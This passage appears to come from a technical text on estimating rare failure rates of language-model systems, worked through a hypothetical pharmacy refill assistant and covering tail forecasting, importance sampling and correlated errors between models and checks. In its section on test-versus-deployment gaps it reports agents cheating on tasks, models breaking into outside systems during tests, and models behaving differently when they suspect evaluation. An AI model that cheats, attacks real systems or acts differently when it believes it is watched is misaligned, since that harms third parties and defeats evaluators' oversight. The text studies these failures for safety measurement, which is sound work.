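When every q(x) is 1 in a million, a million requests give an aggregate risk of 63 per cent. The two systems that each fail on 1 request in 10,000 have the same aggregate risk but differ completely on the other two measures:

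| Risk over 10,000 requests | Every request carries the risk | One request in 10,000 always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate risk | 63% | 63% |
| Worst-query risk | 1 in 10,000 | 1, if a bad request arrives (63% likely) |
| Behaviour frequency, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |

To forecast these risks, Jones and colleagues proceed in five steps:

1. They estimate q(x) for each of *m* evaluation queries. For a specific answer, they can calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive word. For a broader kind of behaviour, they sample many answers and count.
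2. They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln q), which spreads out the very small values.
3. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of S(ψ), the share of queries that score higher than ψ, and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b.
4. They extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the score that only one query in *n* exceeds, ψₙ = −(ln n + b)/a.
5. They convert this score back into a probability, qₙ = exp(−exp(−ψₙ)).

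The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 refill requests has a 1 in 10⁹ chance of a wrong draft, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 10⁶ chance. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is 1 in 10⁴ for 10,000 requests and about 1 in 60 for a million. A test of the original 1,000 requests would almost certainly have produced no wrong drafts, yet the developers would have good reason to expect some requests to carry a substantial risk.

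### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models, using 19 kinds of harmful request and 100,000 generated queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst-query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates are the worse mistake for safety, and the forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

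The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. Since 72 per cent of forecasts were off by at most one order of magnitude, the others must have been off by at least 3.5 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average difference between forecast and actual value was less than 0.02. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers instead of calculating the probability of one specific answer. The average error in that experiment was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75 per cent of forecasts were right about whether any query would fail more than half the time.

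They also tested a less hostile setting, in which 100,000 instructions gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a job and a personality before it answered multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding being switched off. The worst-query forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell curve. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it would do as an agent.

The method assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same source, and the largest deployments in these experiments were at most a thousand times the size of the evaluation set. It also depends on ten scores, so a few unusual queries can change the slope of the line. For the refill assistant, the method could help with wrong drafts but not with the unchecked route, which opens when a call times out. The drafting model's word probabilities can't be used to calculate how often that happens.

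Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, examined why the forecasts go wrong. Noise affects every model and, with ten scores, tends to make the forecast too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that 34 per cent of forecasts were too low, since an unbiased method would be too low half the time. Curvature also causes error, making the forecast too low if the riskiest scores rise faster than a straight line. The most serious error arises when a rare kind of input occurs in use but happens to be missing from the evaluation set, because a line fitted to the common inputs carries no information about it.

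The drug sold in two strengths would have that effect on the refill assistant. The drug accounts for 1 request in 1,000, so an evaluation set of 500 has a 61 per cent chance of containing no request for it. Every score in the set could then fit a line that gives a very low forecast, even though about 1,000 patients a year would receive a wrong draft.

Schwarzer and Niekum found the same kind of underestimate on prompts from real users. They used prompts labelled toxic in a dataset of chatbot conversations and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest value among 2,050 others. These results are a reason to be cautious about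 the accuracy on generated queries, since real prompts are probably more varied.

To make the forecasts more accurate, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tune the model so that its riskiest scores fall on the line. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to keep a password secret. A gentler version of the training reduced the error by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. Training against a risk score can make the score less trustworthy, because a model may learn to lower it without becoming safer. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in the password game by sampling longer replies, and the trained models did not leak the password later in those replies. They have not tried the method on models with more than 8 billion parameters.

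### Making rare failures more common

Engineers can also estimate a small probability by deliberately making the failure more common and then correcting for it. In importance sampling, they draw answers from an altered model that fails more often, and give each failure a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one:

q̂(x) = (1/k) Σⱼ h(yⱼ) × P_original(yⱼ | x) / P_altered(yⱼ | x)

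where h(y) is 1 if answer *y* is a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose an altered drafting model gets 50 of 500 drafts wrong, and each of those drafts is 1,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 drafts from the original model, the developers would have only a 5 per cent chance of seeing even one failure at that rate.

Angell and colleagues build the altered model by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations to push it towards the unwanted behaviour. A stronger push produces more failures, but they resemble the original model's failures less. They therefore search for a setting that keeps the estimate stable, and in some versions let the original model finish an answer that the altered one began. Their estimates agreed with direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough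 to estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000.

That comparison covers only requests that produced at least one failure in 10,000 direct samples, so much smaller estimates, such as the 1 in 8 million for the request in its original wording, remain largely unchecked. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which a pharmacy chain that rents its model over the internet does not have. Angell and colleagues used another model to judge the answers, and the estimate omits any failure that model missed. They also forecast the worst case among unseen queries, with good results, but the evaluation and deployment sets contained rewordings of the same requests, which made the test easier than one with new kinds of request.

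*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) concerns probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It found that a method which assumes parts of a model's internal activations are independent mostly overestimates rare events, because a few extreme activations break the assumption. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes estimating how often rare outputs occur from exploring what they look like. Exploration may be more useful for the refill assistant, because twenty wrong drafts that all involve one drug would show the developers what to repair, even if nobody could say how often such drafts occur.

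### From test counts to an interval

Developers with test results for several kinds of request still have to combine them into a failure rate for actual use. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this for a single model with a method they call HIP-LLM. It takes as input the number of failures in each category of task, a set of priors (curves describing what someone might reasonably have believed before testing) and an operational profile giving each category's share of actual use.

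A simplified version for the refill assistant needs only two categories. Suppose each prior counts as 100 imaginary requests, with anywhere from zero to one failure among them. The developers add these to the real test results and divide failures by requests:

| Kind of request | Test result | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 1 failure in 1,900 | 0.5 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Dose adjusted for kidney function | 2 failures in 100 | 10 to 15 in 1,000 |

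If adjusted doses make up 5 per cent of requests, the weighted average is between about 1.0 and 1.7 in 1,000. At a hospital pharmacy where they make up 20 per cent, the same test results give 2.4 to 3.8 in 1,000. A benchmark score that pools all 2,000 tests would be 1.5 in 1,000 in both cases.

The full method keeps a whole distribution for each prior, so its ranges also reflect the limited number of tests. It also arranges tasks in levels, so that results in one subdomain, such as Python programming, can inform the estimate for a related one, such as C++ programming. Broad domains such as law and programming stay separate. The result can be a range for the failure rate or for the probability that a given number of future tasks will all succeed. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues treat this probability as the proper definition of reliability because it is what users want to know.

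For very rare behaviours, the range of estimates depends mostly on the priors. Suppose the developers add 1,000 imaginary requests, with between zero and one failure, to the 100,000 failure-free trials of the unchecked route. The estimate then ranges from zero to about 1 in 100,000, or from none to ten unchecked orders a year. The width of the range at least shows that the test has not settled the matter, whereas a single prior would have produced one estimate that looked more certain.

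### Differences between tests and actual use

All these methods assume that the test resembles actual use. On a quiet test server, the refill assistant's reviewing call may never time out, and the old connection behind the unchecked route may not exist. Three million requests without a failure there would satisfy the rule of three but give no information about a busy Monday at the pharmacy.

Published failure rates have a similar limitation. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests, gave GPT-6.2 Astra a cheating rate of 0.8 per cent in December 2026 and Gemini 4 Neon 8.0 per cent. Each figure is the average over 25 scenarios in which an agent could cheat on an ordinary task. An agent that cheated in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 per cent. The ranking is informative, but a pharmacy chain can't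 predict how often an agent will cheat in a million requests by multiplying by 0.8 per cent, because the requests it handles are nothing like an equal mixture of those scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. Repeated runs help to show whether an agent cheats consistently, but they don't broaden the range of situations tested.

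Instructions and counting methods can change a rate a lot. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, compares three audits of cheating on a set of cybersecurity tasks. One found cheating in 0.3 per cent of all logs, another found it in 3.4 per cent of successful attempts, and Kouremetis found it in 37.1 per cent of successful attempts. Stricter instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four of the 22 models cheated more.

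The choice of denominator matters most for very rare events. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where its models broke into outside systems during tests. An initial scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, or 1 in 47,000. A later scan of 481 million transcripts of many kinds found four in total, or 1 in 120 million. Neither figure is much use as a failure rate, because all four incidents happened in tests built by one partner, where a configuration error left the models connected to the internet after they had been told they were not. The probability of a break-in under those conditions could be far higher than either figure, while most of the other transcripts gave the models little or no opportunity for one.

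A further problem is that models increasingly suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked for signs of this suspicion inside its models during automated behaviour audits. The suspicion appeared to influence a substantive choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. The essay mainly criticises Anthropic for giving hardly any estimate of how the suspicion changes behaviour, or even in which direction.

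If a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, only the trials in which it does not suspect one count as evidence. If it suspects a test in 43 per cent of 3,000 clean trials, 1,710 remain, and the rule of three gives a bound of 1 in 570 instead of 1 in 1,000. The correction is modest, but it assumes that suspicion is equally common in all kinds of trial. If the model recognises every trial that offers a chance to do serious harm, those trials provide no evidence of how it would behave when it believed the harm to be real, however many are run.

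A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also make its behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people's software during a cybersecurity test. In simulated repetitions, the model often decided on invalid grounds that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Evaluators estimating a failure rate should not simply delete such trials, although nobody yet knows how much weight to give them.

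Developers can reduce the gap by testing on real requests, for instance by having the assistant draft orders for a few months while pharmacists continue to write the ones that are used. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest failure probabilities in live traffic to see how close a model is coming to an unwanted behaviour. Both approaches depend on noticing failures when they occur. Noticing them may become harder with agents. The AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

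### A one-in-a-million behaviour in each representation

In a Boolean hazard model, the unchecked route stays on the list whatever the test results, if somebody thought of it. The developers close the old connection without needing to know whether orders use it once or 30 times a year. The model does not help them if closing the connection is expensive, or if the rare behaviour is a wrong draft that no design change can rule out.

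A fault tree needs a number for event R, the unchecked route, but 100,000 clean trials do not determine one. Several values are defensible, or at least common, and they give very different results in the tree that counts every unchecked order as a wrong dose. The checked path contributes 20 wrong doses a year whichever value is used, as in the original tree.

| Probability entered for R | Wrong doses a year by this route | Share of the total |
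|---|---|---|
| 0, because no test took the route | 0 | 0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000, the true rate | 1 | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000, the average if all rates seemed equally likely before testing | 10 | 33% |
| 3 in 100,000, the 95% upper bound | 30 | 60% |

The last entry makes the route the most important item in the tree, so the chain would spend its money there instead of on the filter. An analyst should therefore record whether a small probability is an estimate or a bound, since the two look the same in the tree.

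Probabilistic risk propagation can carry the whole distribution of possible failure rates through the analysis. If all rates are assumed equally likely before testing, the failure-free trials imply an average of ten unchecked orders next year, a 5 per cent chance that the underlying rate exceeds 30 a year, and a 9 per cent chance of no unchecked orders at all. The estimate also improves as the system is used. If one unchecked order turns up among the first million real requests, the expected number for the following year falls to 1.8. But the first year's figures depend heavily on the starting assumption, and none of the figures include failures by routes missing from the model.

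The developers may not need a precise figure. In the more realistic tree, an unchecked order does harm only if its draft is also wrong, which happens once in 1,000 requests. Even at the upper bound of 30 unchecked orders a year, this route would lead to a wrong dose about once in 33 years, so improving the filter is still the first priority, and 100,000 trials are enough to establish that. This conclusion depends on drafts on the unchecked route being wrong no more often than other drafts. If long and complicated patient records cause both the timeouts and the drafting errors, a much larger share of the unchecked orders will be wrong.

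## Failures that occur together across model calls

Long patient records that cause both timeouts and drafting errors are one example of a link between failures. With language models, such links can take three forms:

- A developer sends the same request to the same model again, and the model repeats its mistake.
- A model has one flaw that spoils many different requests, such as every renewal of a particular drug.
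- Different models, or a model and the check behind it, fail on the same request.

### Asking the same model again

If q(x) is the probability that a fresh draft for request x is wrong, and each draft is a separate sample, then k drafts for that request are all wrong with probability q(x)ᵏ. The chance for a request drawn from actual use is the average of this over the operational profile:

P(all k drafts wrong) = Σₓ P(x) q(x)ᵏ = E[qᵏ]

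It is tempting to take the failure rate per request, p = E[q], and raise that to the power k. The shortcut works only if every request is equally risky, and otherwise gives too low an answer. For two drafts, the difference is exactly the variance of q between requests:

E[q²] = p² + Var(q)

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) gives the same formula for models that solve problems. The formula takes the chance that all k attempts at a problem fail and averages it over problems of different difficulty. The table applies it to three systems that each fail on 1 request in 10,000, assuming that a perfect check triggers the next attempt after each failure.

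| How the risk is spread | Still wrong after one attempt | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request fails 1 time in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a trillion |
| 1 request in 1,000 fails 1 time in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 request in 10,000 always fails | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

One retry therefore makes the top system 10,000 times safer and does nothing for the bottom one.

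Real models fall between these extremes. In *Bank-World* (2026), agents attempted 25 banking tasks eight times each. For Sol, the most consistent of the four models in one setting, two attempts at the same task both succeeded 44 per cent of the time. If all the tasks had been equally hard, Sol would have passed about 4 per cent of them on all eight attempts and failed almost none of them on all eight. It actually passed eight of the 25 tasks every time and failed five every time. A model with a 5 per cent chance of passing a task would fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, so some of those five tasks may be very hard for Sol without being impossible.

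*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) examines many more attempts per problem. The chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially on any single problem, but the average over problems can shrink much more slowly, as a power of k, because the very hard problems come to dominate it. For example, if the problems' chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance that all k attempts fail is 1/(k + 1), or a tenth after nine attempts. If every problem had a one-half chance of success, it would be only 1 in 512 after nine attempts. The paper reports a long tail of hard problems when small models attempted 128 mathematics problems, and a similar tail when attackers tried 159 harmful prompts on leading AI systems. The slow decline is common but not universal, since one model, Llama 3 8B, lacked such a tail under attack.

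Estimates of quantities show why people disagree about whether repeated answers are "independent". Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated. They divided each error into a part common to all of a model's answers to that question and a remainder that changed from answer to answer. For a given question, the remainders were practically uncorrelated. But the common part made up a median of 91 per cent of the variation in error across questions, and averaging leaves it untouched. The expected squared error of an average of N answers is

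μ² + A + B/N

where μ is the model's overall bias, A the variance of the common part between questions, and B the variance of the remainder. Only B/N falls as the team grows. Teams of thirty reduced the error by a median of 1.7 per cent, compared with at least 74 per cent if the answers to each question had also been unbiased. Letting the agents debate brought their answers much closer to one another but hardly any closer to the truth. The largest of these models had 72 billion parameters, so stronger ones may have a smaller common error, but the formula would still apply to them.

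### One flaw across many requests

Even without retries, a flaw that affects many requests at once makes the number of failures vary more from year to year. Suppose the drafting call makes no mistakes in nine years out of ten. In the tenth, a new version of the model confuses two units, and 1 draft in 100 is wrong. The long-run average is still 1,000 wrong drafts a year, but they all occur in the bad year, which has 10,000.

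If ρ is the correlation between failures on any two of N requests, the variance of the yearly total is

Var(total) = N p (1 − p) [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

In this example ρ is only 0.009, which an engineer comparing pairs of requests would barely notice. But over a million requests, it raises the standard deviation of the yearly total from about 32 wrong drafts to 3,000. A fault tree for a single request gives the same average with or without this correlation, 20 wrong doses a year getting past the two checks, so it does not show that the chain should expect none in most years and 200 in a bad one.

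An advantage of clustered failures is that people can notice 200 errors of the same kind and remove them with one correction. Developers can also limit the damage by introducing changes gradually. If they send only 1 per cent of requests to a new version for a month, it will handle about 830 requests, and the unit confusion will spoil roughly eight drafts instead of the 830 it would spoil in a full release. This helps only if a pharmacist reads those drafts, because eight errors are too few to be noticed otherwise.

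### The beta factor and 110 wrong doses a year

Engineers who install a backup pump or relay know that heat, dirt or bad maintenance can disable both units together. The simplest correction is the beta factor, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from the common cause. For k identical components that each fail with probability Q,

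P(all k fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ᵏ

With Q = 1 in 1,000 and a beta factor of 10 per cent, two relays fail together about once in 10,000 demands. If they failed independently, they would fail together once in a million. Adding a third relay hardly reduces the rate of joint failure, because the term βQ does not depend on the number of relays, k.

In the refill assistant, the drafting and reviewing calls both use language models and receive the same request. Suppose half of the wrong drafts come from a misreading that the reviewing call always shares, perhaps of an abbreviation that doctors use in two senses. The filter, which is not a language model, still misses 1 error in 5, and the other figures are the same as in the original fault tree.

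| Source of the wrong draft | Wrong drafts a year | Missed by the second call | Missed by the filter too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading shared by both calls | 500 | 500 | 100 |
| Other errors | 500 | 50 | 10 |

The checked path now delivers 110 wrong doses a year instead of 20. For any beta factor β, the total is

1,000 × [0.2β + 0.02(1 − β)] = 20 + 180β

so every ten percentage points of shared misreading add 18 wrong doses a year.

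The developers would not have found this problem with their test, because it used errors that a person chose rather than errors that arose when a model misread the request. The second call misses 550 out of 1,000 of the errors that the drafting call actually makes. To measure a check properly, the developers need to try it on real mistakes.

The shared misreading also changes which improvement is best. In the original tree, halving the second call's misses reduced the total as much as halving the filter's. Now a second call that caught all the other errors would reduce the total only from 110 to 100, while halving the filter's misses would reduce it to 55.

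The beta factor is a crude tool here because it assumes similar components. The shared misreading accounts for 50 per cent of the drafting call's failures but 91 per cent of the second call's (500 of 550), so an analyst who writes "β = 0.5" has to state which call's failures it refers to. The beta factor also assumes that the common cause always disables every component. Reliability engineers have less strict models. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) mentions both the lethal shock, which disables every component, and the binomial failure rate model, in which a shock disables each component with some probability. If the second call repeated the misreading only 70 per cent of the time and caught it otherwise, the assistant would deliver 80 wrong doses a year.

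### Limits when the dependence is unknown

An analyst who has reliable miss rates but no idea how the checks interact can still put limits on the answer. If n barriers fail with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ)

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) applies the two-barrier version to pairs of language models that judge the same claims. If one model wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false claims and the other 5 per cent, the share that both accept is between 0 and 5 per cent. If their errors were independent, it would be 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the upper limit.

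For the assistant's checks, with miss rates of 10 and 20 per cent, the limits are 0 and 10 per cent of wrong drafts, or 0 to 100 wrong doses a year. The figure of 110 lies outside this range because the shared misreading raises the second call's miss rate from 10 to 55 per cent. With that higher rate, the range is 0 to 200. The limits allow for any dependence between the two checks, but they can be wrong if a miss rate was measured on errors unlike those the check has to catch.

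The probability that all the barriers fail together is at most the failure rate of the best one. If three barriers each fail once in 100 requests and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million requests. Without evidence about dependence, an analyst can guarantee only that they fail together at most once in 100 requests. Adding a fourth barrier of the same quality does not improve that guarantee. To claim credit for more than one barrier, an analyst needs evidence about how often they fail together.

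For two barriers, Gorbett and colleagues also give the exact joint rate in terms of the correlation ρ between their failures:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)]

With the miss rates from the planted errors, this comes to 0.02 + 0.12ρ. Separating errors inside and outside the permitted range gave a figure of 60 wrong doses a year, which corresponds to a correlation of one third. The largest possible correlation is two thirds, which gives the upper limit of 100 wrong doses a year.

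The formula also explains why using models from different companies may achieve little. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models with simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates mattered about as much as the correlation, so a checker with less correlated errors but lower accuracy can leave the joint rate unchanged.

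### Programs written separately

Software engineers encountered correlated failures decades before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, combining a few mediocre programs this way would produce a much more reliable system.

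In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee explained why independence is unlikely even if the teams never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two programs both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

This is the retry formula with a new team in place of a new sample. Suppose a tenth of teams fail on the same 1 input in 100, and no team fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000 on average, and two programs fail together on 1 in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Miller later allowed the teams to use different methods, which replaces the variance in the formula with a covariance. The covariance can be negative, so two programs built by methods with opposite weaknesses can fail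 together less often than independent programs would. This supports giving the refill assistant a check for wrong doses inside the permitted range, where the two existing checks are weakest.

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor, and ran all the programs on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than independence allowed. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 23 AI models, using five coding tools and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected under independence.

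Many programs failed because they computed the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that encloses them, which can be smaller. Programs written by different models in different languages made this mistake, so varying the model and language did not prevent it.

Ron and colleagues also formed every possible trio of programs and found that majority voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The published counts fit a pattern in which 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and one of those 18 also fails on about 10,000 others by itself. In that pattern, outvoting this one program accounts for about four fifths of the improvement. On the 419 shared inputs, voting lowers the failure rate only from 38 per cent for a single program to 31 per cent for a trio. If more than half of the programs had shared the mistake, voting would have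 raised the failure rate on these inputs.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a broader set of tasks by having 12 models write programs for 224 contest problems. A single program that had passed three basic tests was reliable 88 per cent of the time, and a vote among five raised this to 91 per cent. This gain was 44 per cent of what it would have been if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from the same model, the figure fell to 24 per cent, and varying the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed, where a designer most wants a backup.

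Their manual inspection showed that most of the 34 faulty programs for one problem failed for the same reason, even though the programs had 16 different patterns of failed tests. They relied on totals, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's cells were arranged. Two programs that fail on different test inputs may therefore share a misunderstanding that a new input would expose in both.

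### Language models that share mistakes

A reviewing model is most likely to approve a wrong draft when it would have made the same mistake. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared answers from more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33 per cent. Some of the excess is expected because question writers include tempting wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies, which is a greater concern for anyone designing a check. A model acting as judge also overrated models weaker than itself because it accepted the mistakes it shared with them.

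Kim and colleagues simulated the consequences for job applicants. Twenty firms were hiring for the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model rated highest. If the firms had chosen at random and independently, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20 per cent received none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the comparison does not show how many the models rejected because of a shared mistake.

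Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much a panel of models adds to a single one. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. From the average correlation φ between the judges' errors, Kohli calculated the number of independent votes that a panel of k judges is worth:

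n_eff = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ] = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise this number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0 per cent of the items, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. The panel's best member alone was right on 71.8 per cent. Similarly, the best of Tunctürk and colleagues' three models did as well as the three voting together.

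All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators had disagreed, so in some of the 51 cases the judges may have chosen a defensible answer. But when all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. If the pharmacy chain had nine models approve each draft, it should not treat their agreement as nine independent confirmations.

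In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) examined the extreme case in which every available model fails on the same question. Chen calls the rate of such failures β, which is different from the beta factor. It limits the accuracy of any system that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, because the system has no correct answer to pick when every model is wrong. In a test of 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent) wrong. The best single model got 16.4 per cent wrong, so nearly a third of its errors were on problems that every other model also got wrong.

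With only 17 such problems, the 95 per cent interval for the all-fail rate runs from 3.0 to 8.1 per cent. A mistake in the answer key would also make every model appear wrong, and a few such mistakes would noticeably change the rate. The rate also depended on the answer format. When 79 science questions were multiple-choice, almost every question had at least one model that answered it correctly, if only by guessing. When Chen removed the options and asked them again, there were ten that no model answered correctly. A drafting call that must write a dose resembles the version without options.

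Designers can reduce wrong answers in a majority vote by choosing models that differ from one another, although the benefit so far is modest. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how much a compression program could shorten their responses when it compressed them together, which indicates shared structure. Groups of five models chosen to differ on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

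### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Chen also tried to predict the all-fail rate from the correlations between pairs of models, the statistic that developers usually report. A standard statistical model fitted to those correlations predicted that all 67 AI models would fail on 2.1 per cent of the problems, less than half of the observed 5.2 per cent. Using each pair's own correlation instead of the average raised the prediction only to 2.3 per cent. The predictions were accurate for two AI models but increasingly too low as the group grew.

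Coin tosses show why no method based on pairs could be sure of the right answer. Suppose three reviewing models each miss half of the errors in some difficult class. Model A misses an error when a coin shows heads, and model B when another coin shows heads. There are three possible rules for model C:

| Model C misses the error when | Any two models miss it together | All three miss it |
|---|---|---|
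| the coins of A and B differ | 1/4 | 0 |
| its own coin shows heads | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| the coins of A and B match | 1/4 | 1/4 |

In every row, each model misses half of the errors, and both models in any pair miss the same quarter, as expected if the models were independent. An engineer who examined the models only individually and in pairs would find no difference between the rows, even though the three models together might catch every error or miss a quarter of them.

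Chen proves that the same ambiguity exists for any group of three or more, and offers a simple mechanism for the shortfall on the mathematics problems. Suppose a fraction π of requests defeats every model, and on the rest each of m models fails independently with probability a. The all-fail rate is then

π + (1 − π)aᵐ

With π = 0.05 and a = 0.3, two models both fail on 13.6 per cent of requests, and ten models all fail on 5.0 per cent. Adding more models does not visibly lower this rate. Under the standard correlation model, the predicted rate keeps falling towards zero as the group grows.

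The remedy is to count joint failures directly. For the refill assistant, the developers could run both checks on 100 real wrong drafts. They should expect two joint misses if 20 wrong doses a year get through and 11 if 110 do, a difference large enough to detect. Finding the drafts would take most of the work. If 1 draft in 1,000 is wrong, pharmacists would have to read about 100,000 drafts to find 100 wrong ones, which would take nearly 1,700 hours at a minute each.

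Gorbett and colleagues describe a test that takes less work because it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They show two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and if both models do so, they share an error. The developers could similarly ask both calls to assess two drafts for the same patient, one with ten times the dose of the other, where at most one can be right. Counting the cases where both calls accept both drafts gives only a minimum number of shared errors. The test misses cases where both calls reject the right dose and accept the wrong one, because those answers are consistent. Models trained to be consistent make mostly errors of this kind, so a low count from them is weak evidence of safety.

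### Putting a shared cause into the analysis

A Boolean hazard model can include a loss scenario in which the drafting call and the reviewing call misread an abbreviation in the same way and the order goes out. The analyst can use this scenario to derive useful constraints, but not to estimate how likely it is. One constraint might require doctors to write the word in full, and another might keep the drafting call's explanation out of the reviewing call's input.

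In a fault tree, the misreading becomes a basic event, M, with a probability of 0.0005. It takes the place of both a wrong draft and a miss by the second call, so only the filter remains, and the checked path has two minimal cut sets:

P(M, filter misses) = 0.0005 × 0.2 = 0.0001

P(other error, second call misses, filter misses) = 0.0005 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.00001

These are the 100 and the 10 wrong doses a year. Even without numbers, the tree also shows a loss of protection, because two events are now enough to cause a wrong dose on a path that seemed to need three.

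Nuclear engineers combine the two approaches. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) use STPA to identify software failures that could disable several redundant controllers, add them to a fault tree and then estimate their probabilities. They contrast this with industry guidance that makes no estimate and assumes that a shared software fault disables the whole system. For the refill assistant, this would mean assuming that both checks fail on every wrong draft, giving 1,000 wrong doses a year. That figure is safe to use when deciding whether the problem deserves attention. Bao and colleagues object that the industry assumption ignores the protection a digital system does provide, and can lead a plant to pay for dissimilar equipment where the shared fault hardly matters.

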